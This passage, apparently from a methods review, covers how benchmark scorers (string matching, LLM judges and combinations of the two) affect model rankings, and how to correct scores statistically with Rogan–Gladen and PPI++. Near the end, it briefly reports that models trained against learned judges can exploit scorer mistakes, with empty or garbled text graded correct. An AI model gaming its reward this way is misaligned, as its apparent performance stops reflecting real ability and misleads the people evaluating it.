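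A check on the rounding rule raises further doubts about the judge. When Pall removed the 1% allowance, the correlation with the strict ranking was −0.32, and with an allowance of 0.1% it was −0.13. Neither correlation is significant, so the main finding held. But a larger allowance should only make a judge accept more answers, and eleven of the twelve models scored lower with the 1% allowance than with none. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94.33% to 88.67%, and GPT-OSS 20B fell from 1st to 6th. The wording of the prompt evidently affected the judge's scores in ways unrelated to rounding.

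The models didn't run under equal conditions either. Output limits ranged from 200 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to 2,048 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no explicit limit. Pall later reran eleven of the models with a limit of 512 tokens. Ten of the strict scores changed by 4.2 points or less, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill's rose from 75.1% to 85.7%. That moved it from last of twelve to second of eleven under the same scoring rule.

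A higher limit can't explain that rise, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill's original limit was the highest of all. Pall suggests two other causes. The original program cut stored responses to a few hundred characters, and the hosting service may have changed how it ran the model. Whatever the cause, DeepSeek-R1-Distill's last place is weak evidence of how much it knows about financial regulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which moved the most, was no longer available for a rerun.

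IndiaFinBench therefore gives good reason to doubt that the strict ranking reflects the models' knowledge, but little reason to trust the judge's ranking instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro's change is the best supported. Its gain of 76 items is far larger than chance would produce, and its judge score stayed near 95% under all three rounding rules.

#### Response length did not explain it

Among responses that failed strict scoring, Pall found no association between a response's length and whether the judge accepted it, after adjusting for the task and the model. This does not support the obvious explanation that the strict scorer penalizes wordy models.

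This counts against the idea that longer answers are more likely to lose credit, at least among one model's answers to one type of question. Style could still affect the ranking, because adjusting for the model removes the differences between wordy and terse models that could change their order. Length is also a crude measure of style. "50%" and "fifty per cent" are both short, but a string comparison can accept one and reject the other.

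### A crude scorer that ranked models well

The strongest evidence for stable rankings comes from *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024). Its models are now several generations old, but people labelled every answer, so each scorer's ranking can be checked against the human labels. Nine models answered the same 400 TriviaQA questions after seeing five sample questions and answers. Thakur and colleagues compared the human labels with exact match, one-way containment and eleven judge models.

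Ranks are in brackets:

| Model | Human label | Containment | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.50% (1) | 70.00% (1) | 58.25% (3) |
| Llama 2 70B base | 83.75% (2) | 68.00% (2) | 63.75% (1) |
| Llama 2 13B base | 72.75% (3) | 60.00% (3) | 56.00% (4) |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 72.25% (4) | 59.50% (4) | 36.25% (6) |
| Mistral 7B base | 71.75% (5) | 57.25% (5) | 59.50% (2) |
| Llama 2 7B base | 62.50% (6) | 50.75% (6) | 46.75% (5) |
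| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.75% (7) | 44.00% (8) | 20.25% (8) |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 56.50% (8) | 46.25% (7) | 0.25% (9) |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 56.00% (9) | 39.00% (9) | 24.00% (7) |

Containment understated every model's score by 10 to 22 points but swapped only one pair of adjacent models in the ranking. Its rank correlation with the human labels was 0.99, averaged over random selections of six of the nine models, compared with 0.67 for exact match. It was much less accurate on individual answers, with a Scott's π of 0.64, compared with 0.88 for the best judges.

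The formula for the expected score explains the difference. Containment gave each model between 70% and 82% of its human-labelled score, so its error rate was similar across models. For exact match, the share ranged from nearly zero to 83%. Llama 2 13B chat received credit for one answer out of 400, although people accepted 226.

The base models, which have no training in conversation, mostly copied the short format of the sample answers. The chat models more often added words, even though their prompt asked for only a few. Human judges also scored the base models higher, but exact match widened the gap. Llama 2 70B's base version led its chat version by 11.5 points under human scoring and by 27.5 under exact match.

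Mistral 7B's base model is reported to score higher under exact match than under containment. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because any response that equals a gold answer also contains it. The model's second place under exact match may therefore be an error, but the chat models' steep drop doesn't depend on that placement.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that a cheap scorer may be good enough when the aim is only to find the better model, because containment ranked the models at least as well as judges with much higher agreement. Containment's advantage is very small. Across all nine models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B swapped the same pair as containment and one more pair, Llama 2 13B base and Llama 2 70B chat, which were two questions apart according to the human labels.

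The setting also made stable rankings more likely. TriviaQA lists many aliases, and true accuracy ranged from 56% to 91.5%, so most models were far enough apart that moderate differences in sensitivity would not change their order. On IndiaFinBench, by contrast, the judge's scores for all twelve models were within 7.6 points of each other.

### What predicts a reordering

Differences in answering style are the clearest warning sign that the scoring rule may change a ranking. Exact match ranked the older retrieval systems on NQ-Open fairly well, but it became less reliable when the comparison included InstructGPT, which answered in full sentences. The same problem can arise when only the prompt changes. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested models with many prompt templates and found their rankings much more stable under a judge than under rules that match answers mechanically. A new template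 can change how a model writes its answer, and a mechanical rule may then give the model a lower score even though its ability hasn't changed.

Models can also write equally concise answers in different formats, only one of which the scorer parses correctly. This happened when rescoring with Math-Verify reshuffled the Open LLM Leaderboard, and when accepting a pair of parentheses moved a model from last to fourth in the multimodal audit. Strong judges that are given a gold answer handle different formats better, which probably explains why replacing one such judge with another has had little effect on rankings. Chandak and colleagues also saw no sign that the three judges they compared favoured their own answers.

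How much unevenness a ranking can survive depends on how close the models are. Suppose that model A's true accuracy is 80% and the scorer never accepts a wrong answer:

| Sensitivity for A | Sensitivity for B | B overtakes A if its true accuracy is above | Largest true lead that A can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.86 | 79.1% | 0.9 points |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 75.3% | 4.7 points |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 58.9% | 21.1 points |

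A difference of 0.05 in sensitivity between two models is hard to detect without hundreds of labelled answers from each, but it is enough to reverse a four-point lead. Adjacent models at the top of a leaderboard are often less than four points apart.

False positives matter more on very hard benchmarks because most answers are wrong. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and another 7%, and the scorer accepts every correct answer from both. If it also accepts 1% of the first model's wrong answers and 6% of the second's, they score 10.9% and 12.6%, and the weaker model leads. A scorer can therefore rank two models correctly on an easy benchmark and wrongly on a hard one, even if its error rates for each model stay the same.

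## Correcting a reported score for grading errors

Anyone who has estimated a scorer's sensitivity and specificity from human labels can rearrange the formula for the expected score to estimate the model's true accuracy from its reported score.

### From labels to a corrected score

Suppose people label 200 responses and find 100 correct and 100 wrong. If the judge accepted 90 of the correct responses and rejected 70 of the wrong ones, its estimated sensitivity, q1, is 0.9 and its specificity, q0, is 0.7. These are the values in the running example of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Solving the expected-score formula for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

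θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Here p is the reported score, and the denominator is Youden's J. If the judge reports 66%, the corrected score is 0.36 / 0.60, or 60%. The same judge can also report too low a score:

| True accuracy | Expected score from the judge | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | +18 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |

The judge wrongly accepts 30% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. When true accuracy is 75%, each type of error affects 7.5% of all responses, so the errors cancel. The raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 75%, because there are more wrong answers to accept, and too low when it is above 75%.

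The formula also works for string matching, because it uses only the verdicts and the two error rates. If a matcher never accepts a wrong answer, the corrected score is the reported score divided by the sensitivity. In Badshah and Sajjad's study, containment matching marked 40% of responses correct and had a sensitivity of about 0.57. Dividing 40% by 0.57 gives 70%, the same figure the annotators reached. The two figures have to agree because the sensitivity was calculated from the annotators' labels, but the same division would be a reasonable correction for new responses from the same models.

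Correcting a score can't make it reliable if the scorer marks almost every correct answer wrong. Exact match credited Llama 2 13B chat with one of its 226 correct TriviaQA answers, so one more match would have doubled the corrected score and one fewer would have reduced it to zero.

### Why correction widens the interval

A corrected score is less certain than the raw score, because q1 and q0 are themselves estimates. Its approximate variance is:

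Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

The scorer graded n responses without human labels. In the labelled sample, people marked m0 responses wrong and m1 correct. The first term reflects the limited number of test responses. The second comes from uncertainty about the scorer's specificity and matters most when the model is usually wrong. The third comes from uncertainty about the scorer's sensitivity and matters most when the model is usually right. Dividing by J² magnifies all three terms.

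If the judge that reported 66% graded 1,000 test responses and there are 100 labels of each kind, the terms are about 0.00022, 0.00034 and 0.00032. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.0025, so the 95% interval for the corrected score is 60% plus or minus 9.7 points. The usual interval around the raw score is much narrower, at 66% plus or minus 2.9 points, but it excludes the true value. Grading more responses would narrow the corrected interval only a little, to plus or minus 8.4 points even with an unlimited number.

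A weaker judge makes the interval much wider. These figures keep the same sample sizes and a true accuracy of 60%, with sensitivity and specificity equal:

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | ± 4.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | ± 10.7 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | ± 24.7 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | ± 76.8 |

In the last row, the data are compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

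An evaluator who can label only 200 responses could also ignore the judge, label a random sample, and report the share of correct answers. At a true accuracy of 60%, the confidence interval for that estimate is plus or minus 6.8 points, narrower than the 9.7 points from correcting the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives when correction is the better use of the labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for correction to be better, even with unlimited test responses. When both are 0.9, correction is better only for models whose true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%.

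The paper tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two responses. None was accurate enough for its corrected scores to beat human labelling alone. Judges that compare a response with a gold answer are more likely to be accurate enough. The yes-or-no judge that Feng and colleagues tested on EVOUNA had a sensitivity of about 0.80 and a specificity of about 0.97. Under the first paper's condition, correcting this judge's scores would beat human labelling alone for models with a true accuracy between about 6% and 72%.

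### Starting from the human labels instead

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the human score and uses the judge only to adjust it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced a version that decides how much weight the judge deserves. For an accuracy score it works like this:

1. Draw a random sample of the responses and have people label it.
2. Calculate the share of the sample that people accepted.
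3. Calculate the judge's score on the sample and on the remaining responses.
4. Multiply the difference between the judge's two scores by a weight, λ, and add the result to the human score.

Suppose people accept 62% of a sample of 200 responses, while the judge accepts 68% of the sample and 66% of the other 1,000. Because the judge accepts a smaller share of the rest, correct answers seem to be slightly overrepresented in the sample. With λ at 0.53, the estimate is 62 + 0.53 × (66 − 68), or 60.9%.

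The judge's leniency doesn't change the result on average, because it raises both of the judge's scores equally. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI. PPI++ uses the data to estimate the λ that gives the narrowest interval. If the judge is useless, λ will be near zero and the human score will barely change, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula would divide by a J near zero.

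With 200 human labels, 1,000 other responses and the judge from the running example, the PPI++ interval is about plus or minus 5.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the human labels alone and 9.7 for Rogan–Gladen. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance than even the original PPI unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that for right-or-wrong verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance any standard estimator can reach.

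Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human labels for a tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. But the ordinary formula for a proportion, which uses no judge, gives intervals 23 to 26 points wide for samples of this size (41 to 49 labels). The judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, therefore seem not to have made the estimates more precise, even with PPI++.

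A third approach estimates the accuracy and both error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach, which adds a small bias to reduce variance. The basic version lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other basic methods. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few labels.

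### When the labelled sample differs from the test set

PPI++ requires the labelled responses to resemble the unlabelled ones, which *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists among the method's core assumptions. Rogan–Gladen requires only that the scorer's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both sets, so the share of correct answers can differ between them.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* treats this as a strong reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen, because evaluators often label one set of responses and reuse it for later tests. In its simulation, which held true accuracy at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled set, PPI was biased while Rogan–Gladen was not. With λ at 1 and the judge from the running example, PPI's formula implies an error of 10 points when accuracy in the labelled set is 25% or 75%.

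Chen and colleagues assume that chance alone determines which responses get labels, and they leave shifts between the two sets to future work. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. When an evaluator labels a random sample of the responses under test, there is no systematic shift, and PPI++ gives the narrower interval. Rogan–Gladen is better when only old labels are available, provided that the error rates have stayed the same.

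That condition is difficult to meet because harder questions or a new answering style can change a scorer's error rates as well as the model's accuracy, as the results for containment matching showed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* acknowledges that response length, style or prompt type could violate the condition, and suggests estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses.

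### Using one model's error rates for another

One shortcut is to estimate q1 and q0 from one model's labeled responses and use them to correct every other model's score. When two models share the same estimates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. This restores the true gap if the scorer has the same error rates on both models. Otherwise, dividing by J also magnifies the part of the raw difference caused by unequal error rates.

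In the earlier example, model A is right 80% of the time and model B 72%, but the scorer accepts 70% of A's correct answers and 95% of B's. The raw scores are 56.0% and 68.4%. Correcting each score with the scorer's sensitivity for that model recovers 80% and 72%. Correcting both with the sensitivity for B gives 58.9% and 72%, so A's false deficit grows from 12.4 points to 13.1.

Fiedler derived the general error. If the correction for model A uses model B's rates, the corrected score for A is off by:

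[ θ_A × (q1_A − q1_B) − (1 − θ_A) × (q0_A − q0_B) ] / J_B

Dividing by J_B makes the same mismatch cause a larger error when the judge is weaker. PPI++ does not avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ uses another model's labels, removing the bias requires λ = 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

Fiedler then simulated two models whose true accuracies were 5 points apart. In one set of runs, the judge's J was 0.3 for the first model and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the second. The error from shared rates grew steadily with the difference in J. When the difference reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to its nominal 95% coverage throughout.

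#### A corrected difference with the wrong sign

The MMLU-Pro study of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B tested the same shortcut on real responses. The two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each question and the model's reasoning, but not the model's final answer letter or the gold answer. They judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for labels and the rest as the test set. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, to simulate applying labels from an established model to a new model with no labels, in this case Gemma.

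In biology, Mistral Large had a much lower J when judging Gemma (0.094) than when judging Qwen (0.382), mostly because its sensitivity was lower. It accepted 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 98.8% of Qwen's. Correcting Gemma's raw score of 69.9% with the judge's rates for Qwen lowered it to 24.4%, although Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%.

Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 4.8 points. The methods estimated it as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

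| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total number | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, separate labels, twice as many | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

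The shared correction moved a comparison that already had the wrong sign another 20 points away from the truth with Mistral Large as the judge, and another 10 with Gemma 4 31B. Its intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have concluded with some confidence that Qwen was better. Separate rates removed this false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful.

Only PPI++ got the sign right, and it overstated Gemma's lead by 8 to 10 points. With such weak judges, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, so Gemma probably did unusually well on the one-third of questions that Fiedler set aside. PPI++ also gave nearly identical estimates with the two judges, which fits this explanation.

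The mathematics questions show that borrowing rates can fail even when a judge's J doesn't clearly differ between the two models. Gemma truly led by 0.3 points, but the shared correction with Mistral Large as the judge put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler's error formula accounts for 5.4 of the 7.3 points by which the correction understated Gemma's accuracy. PPI++ put Gemma less than 1 point behind, and its intervals included the true value.

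A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On the law questions, Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, scoring them at 72.3% and 69.8% against true figures of 33.4% and 30.8%. Because the two errors were nearly equal, the raw gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model, with an interval, before deciding whether to share error rates. This is sensible, but it requires labels for every model, which cancels much of the labeling saved by sharing. The mathematics result also shows that sharing can be unsafe even when the interval around the difference in J contains zero.

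#### When correction makes a good ranking worse

Random error in the estimated rates can disturb a ranking too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* ranked six models on Chatbot Arena data 100 times, each time with a different random split between labelled and test responses:

| Judge | Share of responses with labels | Exact ranking from raw scores | Exact ranking after correction |
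|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% of splits | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already put the models in the right order most of the time. The correction mostly added noise when there were few labels, but improved the ranking when there were four times as many.

### How many labels a correction needs

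*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates that about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide when its example judge reports a score of 30%. This looks optimistic, since the paper's formula gives a width of about 13 points for 100 labels of each kind and requires roughly 370 labels to get below 10. A reported 30% is also an easy case, because the corrected score is 0% and the interval can extend only upwards. At a reported 66%, the variance formula requires about 560 labels to get below 10 points, even with unlimited test responses.

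Splitting the labels unevenly between correct and wrong responses can help. The paper suggests labelling about ten of each kind first, then choosing the split from the judge's error rates on those labels and its raw score. For the example judge and a reported score of 90%, 200 labels would ideally cover about 168 correct responses and 32 wrong ones. Nobody knows which responses are correct until they are labelled, so this works best with an existing pool of labels.

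For PPI++, the saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of purely human labels that would be equally informative:

effective labels = m / [ 1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N) ]

Here m is the number of labels and N is the total number of responses. The judge in the running example has a ρ² of about 0.39, so 200 labels out of 1,200 responses are as informative as about 295 labels without the judge. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where the gain is about 1.5-fold, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. Containment matching in Badshah and Sajjad's study had a ρ² of about 0.28, which would increase the effective number of labels by a factor of 1.4 at most.

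The table applies this formula to models with a true accuracy of about 60%, assuming an unlimited supply of graded responses. It shows how many labels a 95% interval of plus or minus 4 points requires:

| ρ² | Labels for one model's accuracy | Labels per model for the gap between two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no judge) | 580 | 1,150 |
| 0.4 | 350 | 690 |
| 0.6 | 230 | 460 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 230 |

Labelling both models' answers to the same questions lowers the numbers in the last column if the models tend to get the same questions right. For the many benchmarks with only a few hundred items, labelling every response may take little more work than a correction, and it leaves no grading error to estimate.

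Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. A judge with a reliable gold answer can allow a larger reduction, because it may grade answers far more accurately than the evaluated model produces them.

Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels per model, with a hard minimum of 15. These numbers are meant to keep the statistics valid, not to make the result precise. With 30 labels and a ρ² of 0.4, the interval at 60% accuracy is still about plus or minus 14 points. A small sample can also contain no judge errors, and the correction then leaves the score unchanged even if the judge is wrong several per cent of the time.

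The labels must come from a random sample, and they can't also be used to improve the judge. If an evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt after reading its mistakes on the labelled responses, the judge will look more accurate on those responses than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo therefore advises tuning the judge on a separate set, which requires more human labels.

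## Combining string matching with a judge, and what to report

Statistical correction needs human labels for every model, so many evaluators instead try to prevent grading errors by combining a fixed rule with a language model. The combinations differ in which answers the language model receives and whether it can override the fixed rule.

### A judge only for the failures

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, trained a model to find documents that help a second model answer questions. They scored each answer in three steps:

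1. The program normalizes the response and the gold answers in the same way as SQuAD's script.
2. If the response passes whole-word containment matching, it counts as correct.
3. Otherwise, a judge receives the response and the gold answers, without the question, and decides whether the response contains one of them. If the judge replies "yes", the response counts as correct.

Three graduate students labelled 1,000 answers to check this scorer. The scorer accepted 96.4% of the answers they considered correct, while exact match accepted 15.8%. The judge doesn't account for the whole gap, because the containment check in step 2 already accepts many answers that exact match rejects.

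Like other containment checks, step 2 also accepts some wrong answers, and these never reach the judge. For example, "That statement is not true" passes when the gold answer is "true". Jiang and colleagues therefore removed yes-or-no and true-or-false questions from the training data. On medical benchmarks, where most questions are multiple choice, they used the judge alone.

A stricter first step is safer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers for mathematics. As usual, they accepted very few wrong answers but, on average, only 86% of correct ones. Sending the rejected answers to a small judge raised that share by about 3 points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. Small judges alone could do worse than the combination because they sometimes overthought simple cases.

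*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses a judge more sparingly on its multiple-choice questions, only for responses that a regular expression couldn't parse. A response that clearly picks the wrong letter is therefore marked wrong without going to the judge.

### Why a judge for the failures can only raise scores

In this design the judge can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse. The combined score is therefore the string-matching score plus the share of responses that string matching rejects and the judge accepts.

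The combination rejects an answer only if both scorers reject it. Suppose strict matching has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.99, the judge has 0.95 and 0.90, and their errors are independent. Then:

sensitivity = 1 − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.9875

specificity = 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891

| Scorer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected score if true accuracy is 80% | Expected score if true accuracy is 20% |
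|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matching | 0.75 | 0.99 | 60.2% | 15.8% |
| Judge | 0.95 | 0.90 | 78.0% | 27.0% |
| Either accepts | 0.99 | 0.89 | 81.2% | 28.5% |

Counting an answer as correct if either the string match or the judge accepts it works well on the easy benchmark. On the hard one, it overstates accuracy by 8.5 points because most answers are wrong and the judge accepts a tenth of those wrong answers.

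The two scorers' errors probably aren't independent. For example, an incomplete list of gold answers can make both reject the same correct answer. Depending on how much their errors overlap, the combined sensitivity could be from 0.95 to 1, and the specificity from 0.89 to 0.90. The combination's specificity can never be higher than the judge's.

On IndiaFinBench, the Indian financial regulation benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last under strict matching and tied for seventh under the judge. When Pall counted an answer as correct if either method accepted it, the model tied for first with Llama 3.3 70B at 98.0%. The judge accepted 93 of the 99 answers that strict matching had rejected outside the contradiction task.

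Llama 3.3 70B, tenth under the judge alone, gained because the combined score ignores the judge's many rejections of its strict passes.

The tie for first is weak evidence about which model is best, because all twelve combined scores lie within 3.9 points of each other and the top seven models are within three items. Some of the rescues may also be wrong. Pall reviewed 14 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill's answers on which two judges disagreed, and rejected seven of the ten that the main judge had accepted. The sample is small and contains only disputed answers, so it can't show how many of the 93 rescues were wrong.

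This design also never checks the answers that the first step accepts. In *StudyBench*, the physics and astronomy benchmark, fixed rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B. A judge then accepted 1,753 of the remaining 5,981, which raised the share marked correct from 11.0% to 37.1%. The paper reports a precision of 1 for the rules, but only because it assumes that the judge would have accepted all 739 answers. Judging those answers too would have required about 12% more judge calls.

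### A model extracts, a rule compares

A language model can instead be used only to extract the final answer from the response. A fixed rule then compares that answer with the gold answer or the list of options. The extracting model doesn't need to see the gold answer, so it has less opportunity to favour responses that resemble the gold answer. Better extraction can raise or lower scores, because it may recover a wrong answer as well as a right one.

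MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, works this way. Hasan and Lwowski found that the extraction step cut the spurious effect of MathVista's closest-option rule from 10 points to 0.9 on average, and to at most 1.7 for any of the five models.

The small effect means that the closest-option rule rarely produced a guess, but it doesn't prove that the extracted answers were faithful to the responses. Another part of the audit provides better evidence on this. Claude Opus 4.8 read 130 responses to the industrial benchmark MMAD without seeing the gold answers and recorded which option, if any, each response had chosen. It matched the human label on 127. Most of these were responses that the benchmark's own scorer couldn't parse.

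Extraction works well when the answer is an option letter, number or date. It doesn't help when the right answer can be worded in many ways, because the fixed comparison still rejects wordings that don't match the reference.

### A judge for every response

The third design sends every response to the judge and treats its verdict as final, even when the response exactly matches the gold answer. String matching then serves as a test of the judge.

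*SanSi* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to grade 39,000 answers from 13 runs over the same 3,000 questions. The judge labelled each answer "correct", "partial", "hedged" or "wrong", and only "correct" earned credit. The judge accepted all 9,144 answers that matched a gold answer exactly. *SanSi* also tested the judge on 499 answers attached to the wrong questions, and it rejected every one.

These checks cover only easy cases, but a judge that fails them needs checking. On IndiaFinBench, the judge rejected between 2.8% and 13.5% of the answers that the strict scorer accepted from each model. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since the strict scorer also accepts approximate matches.

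### Cost

String matching takes almost no compute, and running it before the judge saves one call for each answer it accepts. The saving can be small, as in *StudyBench*, where it was only 11% of the calls. *SanSi* saved more by having the judge grade identical answers to the same question only once, which still left every grade to the judge. This reduced 39,000 answers to 13,294 distinct question-answer pairs, about a third as many.

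For a benchmark that runs once per model, grading is usually a minor expense. Chandak and colleagues found that, across 17 models, generating the responses cost far more than judging them. Even with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, generating and grading free-form responses cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they could see the options.

Training is different because the scorer has to run on every practice answer. Huang and colleagues' combination increased training time by 25.7%, even though the judge had only 1.5 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues found that judging every practice answer, instead of only the failures, raised final accuracy on general questions from 58.9% to 59.6%, but they considered this approach too computationally demanding.

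### Repeating and auditing a score

Anyone with the code, the library version and the stored responses can repeat a string match and trace why it rejected an answer. A judge's explanation is easier to read but may not give the real reason for its verdict. Repeated calls to the same judge tend to give similar results. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found the variation small compared with the spread of its leaderboard, but advises caution about close ranks.

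A new version of a judge can change far more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system that selects the best 30% of proposals. The selection changed by 59%, and the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied five version changes in essay grading. All five changed how severe the judge was, but not in a consistent direction. Replacing one strong judge with another has usually mattered much less when the judge compares a short answer with a gold answer, which neither of these tasks involves.

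Commercial judges can also become unavailable. In a *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI told developers that it would retire a set of older models over three to six months, with the first shutdowns on 23 July 2026. OpenAI says a model no longer accepts requests through the standard interface after it is shut down. During the essay study, a provider restricted the researchers' access to one of the judges they were testing.

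Chandak and colleagues argue that open-weight judges have largely solved this problem, because evaluators can keep their own copy. Keeping a copy is the best protection against a judge being withdrawn, but it doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes that even with randomness turned off, a local judge's verdicts can vary with the software that runs it.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

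If a program will read the model's output, the best scorer is that program's own parser. For that purpose, the 93 DeepSeek-R1-Distill answers that only the judge accepted are real failures, as Pall notes, and a combined score would hide them.

If a result is meant to support a claim about a model's knowledge, a judge with the gold answer should grade every response, and people should check a sample of its grades for each model. When the answers are option letters or plain numbers, extracting the answer and comparing it with the gold answer by a fixed rule is easier to audit and probably as accurate.

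Comparing two training methods is harder, because training can change how a model phrases its answers. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with Search-R1, which trains one model both to search and to answer, using exact match as the reward. The scores are averages over six benchmarks:

| Search method | Model writing the answer | Match, then judge | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B | Search-R1 7B | 52.7% | 43.6% |
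| s3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 17.7% |
| Search-R1 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 17.3% |

In the first two rows, each method leads under the kind of scorer used to train it. Search-R1 is ahead of s3 by 25.9 points under exact match and behind by 3.4 under the combined rule. The last row is more informative, because the same untrained model writes the answers from the documents each method retrieved. There, s3 leads by 2.1 points under exact match and 0.4 under the combined rule.

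A scorer that served as the training reward is also a poor choice for the final evaluation, because the model may have learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Huang and colleagues saw this with judges they had trained specifically to grade mathematics. These judges were more accurate than general models on stored answers but easier to fool when used as a training reward. In separate tests, even empty characters or garbled text could be graded correct. *StudyBench* therefore uses only its fixed rules as a reward, and *SanSi* uses its judge only for evaluation.

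### What to report

Recent studies ask for overlapping information:

| Item | What a report should state | Requested or practised by |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, including the required answer format | *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* |
| Extraction | Where the parser looks, which match it keeps, and its fallback | Hasan and Lwowski |
| Comparison | The method, library version and settings | *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* |
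| Judge | The exact version, access date, settings and instructions | *SanSi*, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* |
| Unparseable answers | The rate for each model | Hasan and Lwowski |
| Scores | Results under at least two rules | Pall, Hasan and Lwowski |
| Stored outputs | Every response and verdict | Pall, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* |

Reports need to give a library's configuration as well as its name, because two configurations of Math-Verify can disagree on many answers. They also need to give the extraction rule with the rate of unparseable answers, since a parser can find a letter in every response and still pick the wrong one.

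Several projects have made the record-keeping routine. *JudgeArena* (2026) saves the code version, the exact command and a digital fingerprint of the judge's prompt, so any change in the prompt's wording is detectable. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) releases the judge's raw output, including replies that its program couldn't parse. *ROSE* (2026), a scorer for database queries, labels every score with the judge's name and release month, and old scores keep their labels when the judge changes.

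### Where the advice conflicts or costs too much

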